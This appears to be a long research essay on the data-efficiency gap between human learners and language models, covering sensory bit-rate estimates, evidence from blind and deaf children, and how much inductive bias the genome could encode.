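Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thinks current models have a more basic weakness. He told Patel in a November 2025 interview that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

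He accepts that evolution may explain why people learn some things quickly. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people may inherit a great deal that helps them drive or handle objects. But our ancestors had no use for algebra or computer code. If people also learn these quickly and reliably, he argues, they may have "better machine learning, period".

This is a good reason to doubt that people inherit a special talent for each subject. It is weaker evidence against inherited abilities in general, because a programmer may draw on much older abilities for language, planning and spatial reasoning. People also learn mathematics from textbooks that took generations to refine, but models train on the same textbooks, so good teaching material can't by itself explain why people need less data.

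Sutskever suggests that people may also have a better way of judging their own progress. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model gets a score only when it finishes a task. A value function estimates how well the task is going before it ends. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever suspects that emotions supply part of this judgement in people. He describes a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks.

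If evolution built this system of judgement, part of the better method is inherited. Sutskever also said that a value function only speeds up what a model could learn without one, and he considers poor generalisation the deeper problem. He has ideas about the missing principle but declined to describe them.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) infers that the brain runs a powerful kind of learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. He looks for it in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The cortex contains about 100 million repeating units with broadly similar wiring, and he thinks it starts out largely random and runs much the same learning algorithm throughout. People invented farming, science and rockets with this one design. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but nobody has turned one into a program with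 anything like its abilities.

His argument about driving accounts for the years of experience a teenager has before the first lesson. Suppose a general learning program could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. Companies would surely have used it, he argues, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of driving hours alone, but it doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm from other factors. Such a program might also need a larger network than a car's computer can hold.

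The brain is proof that a physical system can learn this well, but its method might still be complicated to write down or need a lot of computation to run on computer chips. Sutskever suggests that neurons may do more computation than researchers assume, which could make the method harder to reproduce.

### Opposite forecasts from the same premise

Byrnes expects the discovery of the brain's method to change AI abruptly. He thinks a system with the right algorithm could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help, which he does not think language models will ever be able to do. He guesses that one consumer gaming chip would be enough to train such a system from scratch. A small group could then produce extremely powerful AI with little warning. He bases the hardware estimate mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain does. Data efficiency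 alone would not support the estimate, because using less data can take more computation.

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, also thinks current AI lacks an efficient way of learning, but concludes that human-level AI is far off. Bouchard puts the chance of it arriving by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. Bouchard argues that more data can't make up for slow learning because the data for many jobs doesn't exist. Therapists, for example, rarely record their sessions because of privacy. Bouchard also argues that a slow learner can't keep up when conditions keep changing.

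Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II. Someone who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have 23 years of practice. Bouchard says AlphaStar played 60,000 years' worth of games against itself, over 2,500 times as much. The system's published training details imply about 13,300 years, which is just under 600 times the human total. Even so, AlphaStar is weak evidence about today's language models, which can adapt to new material in a prompt.

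Bouchard also argued that AI could not do real research without learning efficiently, and that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any scientific or academic field. The second claim is no longer true, because AI systems have since solved major open problems in mathematics. Evidently a system can need far more data than people do and still make discoveries, at least where a computer can check the answer.

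The two forecasts are closer on dates than they first appear. Byrnes has tended to guess 5 to 25 years. In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Bouchard lists data efficiency as one of six obstacles, thinks it very unlikely that all six will be solved within five to ten years, and declines to guess whether the wait will be 30 years or 120. They disagree more about whether one discovery would be enough. Byrnes expects a single algorithm to supply all the missing abilities, while Bouchard treats planning, reliability and the rest as separate research problems.

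Patel expects current methods to be very profitable for common office tasks, because a company can train a model once and use it in billions of sessions. He still bets that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI systems could first automate AI research and then invent a learning algorithm as data-efficient as a person.

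Investors have started to fund the search. Flapping Airplanes, a startup founded by Ben and Asher Spector and Aidan Smith, raised $180 million before it had a product. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, its founders are considering new loss functions and may abandon gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's parameters. They take ideas from the brain but do not plan to copy it. *This Sequoia-backed lab thinks the brain is 'the floor, not the ceiling'* (Bellan, Korosec and colleagues, 2026) reports that the founders aim to make models 1,000 times more data-efficient. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than current models, so even if it succeeds, people would still be 100 to 1,000 times more data-efficient than its models.

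## The view that the comparison is unfair

The search for a new learning method makes sense only if the data gap comes from the way people learn. In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), Samuel Knoche argues that most of the gap comes from comparing unlike things. He thinks several separate differences between people and models add up to what looks like a single unexplained gap.

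People bring years of earlier experience to almost any task, while the models in the most striking comparisons start from random parameters. People also inherit brain structure and drives, such as curiosity, that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Children hear words while they see, touch and move, so they often know what a thing is before they learn its name. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, perhaps 15 times as many as the largest models have parameters, and larger networks usually need less data. Text was so easy to get that developers rarely tried to make models learn more from each page. They also haven't given language models a general world model, a learned simulator in which a system can plan or practise without gathering new experience.

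Which cause matters most depends on the task. For games, Knoche puts the most weight on what players already know, for example that keys open doors. For driving, he thinks the main cause is probably the size of the network, which has to fit on a computer in the car. He doesn't rank the causes for language, but he stresses the sensory stream and what children learn from it before they talk.

Knoche does not estimate how much each cause contributes, so the list shows only that known causes could explain the gap. No single cause would have to be huge, because independent advantages multiply. Five tenfold advantages would produce a 100,000-fold gap, not far below the usual figures for language. But these causes are not independent. For instance, a toddler's years of watching the world count as both earlier experience and sensory data.

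Knoche also doubts that the brain has a better way of adjusting its connections than neural networks do. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to calculate how much each parameter contributed to it. The brain almost certainly does something else. But *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen (2024), points out that researchers have been proposing rules a brain could plausibly follow since 1949, and that every one has performed worse than backpropagation or at best about as well. This is a good reason not to expect neuroscience to supply a ready-made replacement, but it is weaker evidence about the brain itself, because nobody knows whether the brain uses any of these rules.

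If Knoche is right, the data gap supports neither Byrnes's forecast nor Bouchard's. Most of the remedies Knoche lists, such as larger models and practice inside world models, save data by using more computation. He therefore sees no reason to expect anyone to train human-level AI on a gaming chip, or to think that AI research lacks a major ingredient. In a reply to Byrnes, he accepted that a few ideas are still missing, especially about how to train a world model that helps with new tasks, but he doesn't expect them to look exotic.

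Byrnes rejects the idea that the brain is something like an enormous language model, partly because brains keep learning throughout life and their wiring looks nothing like a language model's. He grants that the idea is possible in principle and would explain both the brain's abilities and its data efficiency. He also objects to treating replay as a way for people to get more data. Someone going over yesterday's events in their head pays little attention to what is in front of them, so the replay takes the place of new experience.

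### LeCun's estimate

The best-known attempt to put a number on the sensory stream comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, he assumed that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and that the two optic nerves have 2 million fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second:

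$$2 \times 10^6 \times 10 \times 5.76 \times 10^7 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

LeCun compared the child's data with the 10 trillion tokens used to train a language model. At 2 bytes each, the tokens take up $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes, so the child has received over 50 times as much data. On these assumptions, a baby has received more data than the model after 300 waking hours, within about a month of birth. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun concluded that most of what people know comes from observing and interacting with the world, not from language.

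The weakest number is the estimate that each fibre carries 10 bytes, or 80 bits, a second. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) studied the retinas of guinea pigs. According to Live Science, they calculated that 100,000 ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve, send about 875,000 bits a second, or about 9 bits a second per cell. A human retina has around ten times as many ganglion cells, so it would send roughly 10 million bits a second.

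LeCun has since lowered his estimate, and by September 2025 he was using 1 byte a second per fibre. In *World Models* (2026), a lecture at Brown University, he put the four-year-old's data at $1.1 \times 10^{14}$ bytes and the text used to train a typical language model at $0.9 \times 10^{14}$ bytes. He still concluded that the child had seen more, but the child's advantage had fallen from fiftyfold to about 20%.

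Using a similar rate, Knoche estimates that a 12-year-old has received 15 times as much data through vision as 40 trillion tokens of text contain. He assumes 10 bits a second per fibre and a million fibres per eye, and adds only 20% for the second eye because both eyes see much the same scene. For the text, he assumes 4 characters per token and 1 bit of information per character. The same method gives a four-year-old with LeCun's 16,000 waking hours about 4 times as much data as the text. Knoche thinks hearing, touch and the other senses might double the child's total.

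The rate per fibre is still uncertain. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* cites averages of 13 and 21 bits a second for two groups of guinea pig cells, but only 2 to 3 bits for rabbit cells responding to flashing spots. Putting 2 and 21 bits into Knoche's calculation gives the 12-year-old between 3 and 32 times as much data as the model.

### Where to count the bits

Where in the nervous system we count the data makes a much bigger difference. *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, an earlier essay on LessWrong, starts from the 130 million light-sensitive cells in the eye and estimates 153 petabytes of visual data by age 30. As one commenter replied, the retina discards almost all of this before anything reaches the optic nerve.

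The visual system continues to compress the signal after that. *The restless brain*, a neuroscience review, estimates that 1 million bits a second leave the retina and only 10,000 reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives input from the eyes. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the senses together gather about a billion bits a second, while human behaviour proceeds at about 10. Multiplying each rate by 200 million waking seconds gives these totals:

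| Point of measurement | Bits per second | Total by age 12 | Relative to 40 trillion tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the senses | 1 billion | 200,000 trillion | 1,250 times as much |
| Optic nerves (Knoche) | 12 million | 2,400 trillion | 15 times as much |
| Leaving the retina (low estimate) | 1 million | 200 trillion | 1.25 times as much |
| Reaching the visual cortex | 10,000 | 2 trillion | 1/80 as much |
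| Behaviour | 10 | 2 billion | 1/80,000 as much |

So, depending on the measure, the same child can have over a thousand times as much data as a language model or a tiny fraction as much. The measure also affects how important language looks. By Knoche's method of counting text, the 100 million words a 12-year-old has heard contain roughly 500 million bits. That is less than a millionth of what passes through the optic nerves, but about a quarter of the total at 10 bits a second.

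Zheng and Meister based their figure on nearly a century of research on how fast people think and act, including the performance of memory champions. Most results fall between 5 and 20 bits a second. According to Scientific American, they also calculated that everything a person learns in a lifetime would fit on a small thumb drive. Some critics replied that the brain may process far more unconsciously. Meister told Caltech Magazine that this is possible in principle, but that he knows of no case in which someone provably learned much faster than expected through unconscious processing.

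Even so, 10 bits a second may underestimate a child's training data. That figure describes how quickly people can make choices and report what they remember. Looking at a room for a minute could slightly improve a child's sense of depth without adding anything the child could report.

### Redundancy

Branwen considers the raw bit rate meaningless because most sensory input is extremely repetitive and predictable. At Knoche's rate, someone who looks at a computer screen for an hour receives about 40 billion bits through the optic nerves, but most of them repeat the same view of the desk and wall.

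Branwen notes that image models usually represent a picture with a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, and that fairly small models learn to handle them. If the eyes take in three new views a second and each takes 300 tokens, a 12-year-old has seen 180 billion tokens of images, less than half a per cent of a 40-trillion-token training set. This is close to Patel's estimate for all the senses. Knoche says that the sensory stream plausibly matches or exceeds the largest training sets even when counted in tokens, but his own calculation is in bits and assumes 4 million bits per view, about as much as a good-quality photograph file.

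The truth could be in between. Image tokens can hold far more information than text tokens, and a model that works with 300 of them misses fine detail. But Knoche's comparison favours the child. His figure of 1 bit per character assumes a reader who knows the language well enough to predict most of the text. For vision, he removes only the repetition that the retina removes. To treat the two equally, he would also have to remove whatever a child can predict from knowing the room, the furniture and the people in it. Knoche acknowledges that he has not subtracted this longer-term repetition, and nobody has a good estimate of how much information would be left.

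LeCun accepts that video is more redundant than text, but sees this as an advantage. According to Le's notes on his argument (*Model Distillation*, 2025), a system needs redundancy to learn by prediction. In television static, no part of the picture helps to predict another, so static contains more information per second than any film, but nobody can learn anything from it. A ball that rolls behind a sofa and comes out on the other side adds few new bits, but a baby can learn from it that objects continue to exist out of sight.

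This is a good answer to the claim that redundant data is worthless, but it also undermines LeCun's comparison. If learning depends on predictable patterns, the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika, LeCun says that learning from video is much harder than learning from text because most of the detail is unpredictable. Someone who drops a bottle knows that it will fall and perhaps splash, but not where each drop will land. LeCun's solution is to train systems that discard such details and predict only a simplified description of the scene, so by his own account a good learner should ignore much of the data he counts.

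A child also learns less from each repeated view. A baby may still learn something from the tenth ball that rolls behind the sofa, but probably not from the ten-thousandth. Branwen makes a similar point about the idea that children learn efficiently because they choose what to look at and ask questions. A learner that picks its own examples can in theory need far fewer of them, but he observes that children will watch the same video hundreds of times.

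Machines can also have plenty of video. LeCun points out that people upload 16,000 hours of it to YouTube every 30 minutes. V-JEPA 2, a system he describes in the Brown lecture, learned from a million hours, over 60 times what a four-year-old has seen. It acquired some common sense about physical events, but LeCun says robots still fall far short of a ten-year-old, who can clear a table and fill a dishwasher without practice. Online video differs from a child's experience because a child can pick things up and see what happens. Still, the result suggests that a shortage of visual data is not the main obstacle. LeCun thinks AI needs a different method as well as different data, and his company, AMI Labs, is trying to develop such a method. He agrees with Knoche about how much data children receive, but is closer to Patel on what is missing.

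Branwen adds that training models on images as well as text has not greatly changed how fast they improve with more data. Byrnes argues that anyone who counts what a sighted child sees should also count the images and video that developers use to train frontier models.

### Children who cannot see or hear

Patel's point about blind and deaf people, which Byrnes also makes, is stronger the more sensory data those people miss. Byrnes recalls that over 99% of sensory data is visual, though he says he has not checked the figure and that how to count the data is controversial. If the figure is right, people born blind receive less than a hundredth of the usual amount. At 1% of Knoche's visual total, a blind 12-year-old would have received 24 trillion bits, about a seventh of the amount in the text corpus.

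That calculation depends on how much data the other senses supply. Knoche guesses that they might double the total, which would mean they supply about as much as vision and would leave a blind child with plenty of data. The older LessWrong essay put their share at under 4%, although its method ignores compression in the nerves.

Research on blind children's language supports Byrnes more directly. In *Language and Experience* (1985), the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found that blind children, after a somewhat slow start, learned to talk much as sighted children do. They even gave sensible meanings to words about seeing. When the researchers told a blind girl called Kelli to "look up", she kept her head still and reached upwards with her hands, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads back. To Kelli, looking at an object meant exploring it with her hands,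 while touching it meant only making contact. She could not have learned this from sight, so she must have relied on how people used the words and what was within her reach when they used them.

Blind babies do usually start reaching for objects and crawling later than sighted babies, since they have less reason to move toward a toy they cannot see. They mostly catch up, which suggests that vision makes some things quicker to learn, but that children can learn them in other ways.

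Language learning in deaf children shows that some data matters much more than its size in bits would suggest. Deaf children whose parents sign to them from birth pass the main milestones in sign language at about the same ages as hearing children do in speech. But more than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, few of whom know a sign language when the child is born. Unless hearing aids or cochlear implants give them good access to speech, these children may receive very little language for years while seeing and touching as much as any other child.

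The effects can last into adulthood. *Linguistic ability and early language exposure* (Rachel Mayberry, Elizabeth Lock and Hena Kazmi, 2002) compared deaf adults who had all learned American Sign Language at school age or later. Those who had been born deaf and had received little language as small children did much worse at sign language than those who had learned to speak before they lost their hearing. Deaf adults who had signed from infancy later learned English about as well as hearing people who had grown up with another spoken language, so deafness itself does not explain the difference.

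Late access to language also delays some kinds of reasoning about people. In *Language and theory of mind*, Brenda Schick and colleagues (2007) tested whether deaf children understood that someone can believe something false. Children with deaf, signing parents did as well as hearing children, but deaf children with hearing parents were behind, even on tasks that required little language.

Branwen's version of the reply is that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. He cites no study, but Jeffery Braden's research review, *Deafness, Deprivation, and IQ* (1994), broadly supports him on deaf people's nonverbal reasoning. It found that their average scores were close to hearing people's on nonverbal tests and much lower on verbal tests. But attributing the language difficulties to deafness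 or blindness in general is misleading, as Kelli and children who sign from birth show.

There is much less evidence from people who can neither see nor hear. The most famous example, Helen Keller, lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, after more than a year of ordinary experience. She was six when Anne Sullivan began to teach her words by spelling them into her hand, and she later graduated from Radcliffe College. People who are deafblind from birth are rare, and the infections and genetic conditions responsible often affect the brain too. We therefore cannot infer from their average abilities how well a healthy brain would learn from touch, taste and smell alone.

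A few years without language can do more lasting harm than a lifetime without sight, even though language makes up a tiny share of the bits a child takes in and sight makes up most of them. Timing could explain part of this, because young children learn a first language more easily than older ones do. Language also lets a blind child learn from what other people have seen.

A blind child still has sources of information that a model trained only on text lacks. The child can hold a cup while hearing the word for it, notice when it is empty and ask for more. The ratio of 250,000 training words to each word a 12-year-old has heard omits this information, so it exaggerates how little data the child needs. We cannot work out the size of the exaggeration by counting bits, but the progress of blind children suggests that, at least for grammar and general reasoning, it is far smaller than the volume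 of visual data implies.

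## Whether the genome can hold human inductive biases

Blind and sighted children take in very different amounts of data but inherit much the same genes. Genes could explain how both learn from so little data if they gave every child a strong inductive bias towards the right conclusions about language, objects and people. The genome is far too small to store a trained model's parameters, and Patel rejects this explanation for that reason in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. But a genome can greatly reduce the amount of data a learner needs without storing any parameters.

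### How much information the genome holds

Each letter of DNA is one of four chemicals, so it carries at most 2 bits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, so it holds at most about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. Patel gives 3 gigabytes, which is the size of a text file that uses one byte for each letter. Everyone has two copies of the genome, but they are so alike that the second adds little information.

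Much of this DNA probably does nothing useful. According to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024), the genome has roughly 20,000 genes that code for proteins. These make up 1 to 2% of the genome, or about 11 megabytes, and some of the rest controls when and where cells use them. Chris Rands and colleagues (2014) compared the human genome with those of other mammals and estimated that natural selection preserves about 8.2% of it. In 2023 the Zoonomia project compared 240 species and estimated at least 10.7%. These shares equal 60 to 80 megabytes.

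Only some of the genome's information concerns the brain. More than four in five genes are active somewhere in the brain, but most of them also have routine functions in other organs, so nobody can say exactly how much of the genome is for building a brain.

The part of the genome that separates people from other apes is much smaller. The Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium (2005) found about 35 million single-letter differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes, and 5 million insertions and deletions. If 8.2% of the single-letter differences fall in the preserved part, and half of those arose on the human side, about 1.4 million of them could matter. Recording where each change is and what the letter became takes around 10 bits, so the whole list would fit in about 2 megabytes. Including insertions and deletions would lengthen the list, but preserved DNA changes more slowly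 than the rest, which would shorten it.

A genome also needs a living cell to read it, and a fertilised egg contains proteins and chemical marks on the DNA that might carry extra information. But other mammals have very similar machinery, so it probably adds little that is specific to people.

### Zador's argument for innate structure

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) compared the genome's capacity with the information needed to list the brain's connections. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, so it takes 37 bits to name the neuron at the far end of a connection. With 100 trillion connections, the list would need $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

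The worm *C. elegans* has a genome large enough to list all the connections between its neurons. A table of every possible connection between its 302 neurons takes about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold 200 million. The human genome is only about 30 times larger than the worm's, but the human brain has over 300 million times as many neurons. The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing connections rather than a list of them. A rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size.

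Zador nevertheless thinks that animals rely more on innate structure than on clever learning. Many AI researchers had inferred from how quickly children learn that the brain must have a powerful, undiscovered learning algorithm. He replied that many animals are competent too soon after birth for any learning algorithm to explain. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents.

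Evolution would favour inborn ability because an animal that starts life with 98% of its adult ability will usually leave more offspring than one that starts with 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. Learning is useful when the world changes faster than genes can. A fruit-eating animal, for example, can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but must learn where the local fruit trees are.

In many of Zador's examples, innate structure helps the animal learn. When young rats first leave the nest, certain cells in their brains immediately begin to fire when the rat is in particular places, forming a map. The rats learn each map using an innate ability to form them. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them, and then learn to recognise individuals. Zador suggests that the brain's language areas similarly help children learn whichever language they hear.

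Like Knoche, Zador objects to comparing a neural network's training only with what a child learns. Evolution has also extracted regularities from the lives of quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years, so he says the network's training could just as well be called "supervised evolution" as "supervised learning".

His evidence is much stronger for spiders and mice than for people, who he says spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal. A deer mouse can inherit its burrow design because the same design works in every generation, but a child has to learn the vocabulary of Dutch. He also sees no evidence that human brains use any fundamental principle that mouse brains lack. If they don't, children must be able to learn language because of a modest genetic addition to what other mammals have, a larger brain, or both.

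Zador suspects the bottleneck is an advantage, because only general rules are short enough to fit in the genome, and general rules are more likely to work in new situations. He points out that evolution could have made our genome larger, since the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times the size of ours. The comparison is weak evidence, because most of the extra DNA in very large genomes consists of repeated sequences that add little information.

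### Squeezing a network through a bottleneck

Five years later, Zador and three colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). They used a small network to generate the weights of a large one. Each neuron in the large network has a label made of binary digits. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces all the large network's weights. The small network has far too few parameters to store each weight separately, so it has to find patterns in them. In a real brain, molecules on cell surfaces play a similar role to the labels and help growing nerve fibres find their targets.

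The aim is to find a "genome" $G$ that minimises:

$$J = E_0(G) + \lambda H(G)$$

$E_0(G)$ is the large network's error before any training of its own, $H(G)$ is the size of the genome, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on size. In practice, Shuvaev and colleagues chose a size and then minimised the error. They trained the large network on its task for a while, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, used the small network's output as the large network's new starting weights, and repeated the cycle 500 times.

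The large networks then did well at birth, so to speak. A network with random weights gets about 10% right on either of these image tasks:

| Task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
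| Photographs in ten categories | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

In the digit task, 1,973 parameters were enough to generate 636,010. Shuffling the generated weights reduced the initial accuracy to chance, so the pattern of connections mattered, not just the range of their strengths. In the video game BeamRider, a network compressed about 3,500-fold started out playing nearly as well as a trained one.

Compression sometimes improved behaviour too. Ordinary networks trained to make a simulated cheetah run often learned to make it tumble or slide on its back, while networks compressed 4.9-fold made it run normally. When gravity was 50% stronger, the compressed networks did badly at first but adapted much faster than full copies of a trained network, which had to unlearn their old ways of moving.

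Results on new image tasks were mixed. A network that inherited compressed weights for recognising digits learned to recognise clothing more slowly than one that started from random weights. The photograph network transferred better to reading house numbers. Copying all its weights reduced the training needed from about 20 passes through the data to one, and the compressed version did just as well with 92 times fewer parameters. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers slowed learning, probably because those layers had specialised in the old categories.

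Compression gave networks a higher starting level on their original task, but to the researchers' surprise, they then learned no faster than the others, improving along the same curve. A head start improves data efficiency, but newborn babies can't say or understand any words, so this kind of inheritance is a better explanation of how a colt walks than of how a child learns language.

Evolution could also select directly for fast learning. In *Complex computation from developmental priors*, researchers evolved compact wiring rules by selecting the networks that performed best after a few steps of training, rather than before training. The resulting networks could learn related skills quickly.

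Shuvaev and colleagues compressed networks by factors of up to a few thousand, but a brain would need a factor of about 600,000. They argue that their method should work better for larger networks, because the labels that identify neurons grow slowly. Ten binary digits can distinguish 1,000 neurons, and 37 can distinguish 100 billion. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, found something similar on a small scale. They used a generator with three layers of 16 neurons to connect the modules of a memory network. As they made the memory task longer, the generator needed hardly any more parameters, whereas the number grew steadily when they trained the connections directly. They did not count training examples, so their result doesn't show whether the generator improves data efficiency.

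Another difference from evolution is that Shuvaev and colleagues copied what each large network had learned back into its genome, which animals cannot do. Evolution has to find good wiring rules through variation and selection, which is much slower.

### Why a short rule can save a lot of learning

The convolutional layer, a successful design in machine vision, shows how little space a strong inductive bias can take up. Suppose a layer of a network receives a picture of 28 by 28 pixels and has one unit for each pixel. If every unit connects to every pixel, the layer has $784 \times 784 = 614{,}656$ weights to learn. In a convolutional layer, each unit connects only to the 3-by-3 patch around its own position, and all units use the same nine weights, so the layer has only those nine to learn. One sentence is enough to state both restrictions, and it would be no longer for a picture with a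 billion pixels.

A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position in a picture, so when it learns to detect a vertical edge in one corner, it can detect the same edge everywhere else. A fully connected network has to learn this separately for each position. Sharing weights helps because objects look much the same wherever they appear. It would make learning from a spreadsheet harder, since neighbouring columns may be unrelated. Zador describes convolution as the sort of constraint one would expect evolution to find. Its inventors took the idea partly from the visual cortex. The brain can't copy convolution exactly, because each synapse has its own strength, but genes can restrict neurons to small patches of the visual field.

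A genome does not have to specify a unique wiring diagram, either. In *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias*, Bordelon and Pehlevan worked out how the neural representation of a stimulus affects the number of examples the brain needs to learn about it. They found that many different patterns of neural activity give the same inductive bias. Development can therefore be quite noisy, as long as it produces one of the patterns that work.

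So Patel's conclusion does not follow from the size of the genome alone. He would also need to assume that a prior takes up as much space as the knowledge it helps someone acquire, and convolution is a counterexample. He partly accepts this, since he suggests that evolution found good loss functions and hyperparameters (the settings that control how a network learns), which are both priors.

The genome's limited size also constrains the better learning algorithm that Patel, Sutskever and Byrnes think people have, because the genome would have to hold the instructions for building it as well as any inherited biases. We therefore can't use the size limit to decide whether the algorithm or the biases explain the data gap. The limit only rules out the idea that people inherit a vast store of detailed knowledge, such as the billions of facts in a language model.

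### How many examples a prior can save

In a simple setting, we can calculate how much a better prior improves a learner's guarantee. Suppose a learner writes each possible rule as a string of bits, using a code in which no string is the beginning of another, and picks the shortest rule that fits all its examples. The true rule takes $L$ bits. The learner wants an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$, and accepts a probability $\delta$ of failing. The number of examples $m$ it needs is at most:

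$$m = \frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 1987 and named it after Occam's razor. The proof is short. A rule that is wrong more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time has at most an $e^{-\varepsilon m}$ chance of fitting $m$ random examples. At most $2^L$ rules are as short as the true one, so the chance that any bad rule among them fits all the examples is at most $2^L e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the formula.

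If the true rule takes 10,000 bits to describe, a learner needs at most about 693,000 examples to reach 1% error with 95% probability. If evolution provides a better code that describes the same rule in 9,000 bits, the bound falls by about 69,000 examples, to about 624,000. The 1,000 bits saved equal 125 bytes, a tiny fraction of the genome. If the new code also shortens the descriptions of other rules, the learner benefits each time it learns one of them.

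The bound is a worst-case guarantee, and learners often need far fewer examples than that. The actual saving could therefore be much smaller than 69,000.

There is also a limit on how much a genome can help, if we compare it with an ideal learner. Such a learner considers every hypothesis that a computer could express, and halves a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra bit in its description. One of those hypotheses is that the data are whatever a newborn with a human genome would predict. If that genome takes $g$ bits to describe, the ideal learner gives this hypothesis a prior probability of about $2^{-g}$. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the newborn's inherited way of learning gives to everything it will experience, and $M(x)$ the probability that the ideal learner gives to the same data. Then:

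$$-\log_2 M(x) \leq -\log_2 P(x) + g$$

Each logarithm is a lifetime total of prediction error, measured in bits. The genome can therefore make the child's total error at most about $g$ bits lower than the ideal learner's, however long both learn. For example, if the hidden numbers are powers of two, which Ben thought 10,000 times less likely than even numbers, he will predict worse than Ana for a while. But his total error will never exceed hers by more than about 12 bits, because by then the data will have overcome his prior.

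For the preserved part of the genome, $g$ is roughly 500 million bits. At 5 bits a word, that is about the information in the 100 million words a 12-year-old has heard, so this limit rules out very little. For the roughly 2 megabytes that arose since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, the limit is about 15 million bits, or 3 million words of speech, which an average American toddler hears in under six months. So if children were ideal learners, these recent changes could explain only a small part of their advantage.

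But children have limited computation, and the cap doesn't apply to such learners. Suppose a computer encrypts a stream of numbers with a 256-bit key. Someone who inherits the key can decode the stream and predict it easily, while someone without it sees only noise and never improves, assuming the cipher is secure. The 32-byte key therefore prevents an unlimited amount of prediction error. An ideal learner without the key would try every possible key, and would have at most about 256 bits of extra prediction error.

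The regularities in speech and vision are presumably easier to find than an encryption key, but a child may still not be able to find all of them in a few years of waking life. Evolution has searched for hundreds of millions of years, and its results might fit in a few megabytes and still reduce the data a child needs by far more than the ideal-learner limit suggests.

### What evolution might have stored

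One way the genome might hold inductive biases is as wiring rules, which can be very short. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who evolved only the probabilities that one type of neuron connects to another. Their networks could compute and control movement to some extent before any learning. Ten types of neuron need only 100 such probabilities, however many neurons there are.

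Learning rules can be shorter still. A simple one changes the strength $w$ of a connection according to the activity $x$ and $y$ of the two neurons it joins:

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(Axy + Bx + Cy + D)$$

A plasticity rule with five parameters, $\eta$, $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$, is enough to control the learning of 100 trillion synapses. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) reviews attempts to evolve compact sets of such rules, for example by making similar connections share one. The difficulty is finding a rule that trains networks better than backpropagation does.

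Genes also control when different parts of the brain are easy to change. They can let one part settle early and keep another flexible for years, so that children learn to see before they learn to plan. Deaf adults who were first exposed to a language at school age have lasting difficulties with language, which suggests that timing matters for learning it. *Neural rhythms as priors of speech computations* proposes that development also sets how circuits respond over time, which could make them suited to the rhythms of speech from the start.

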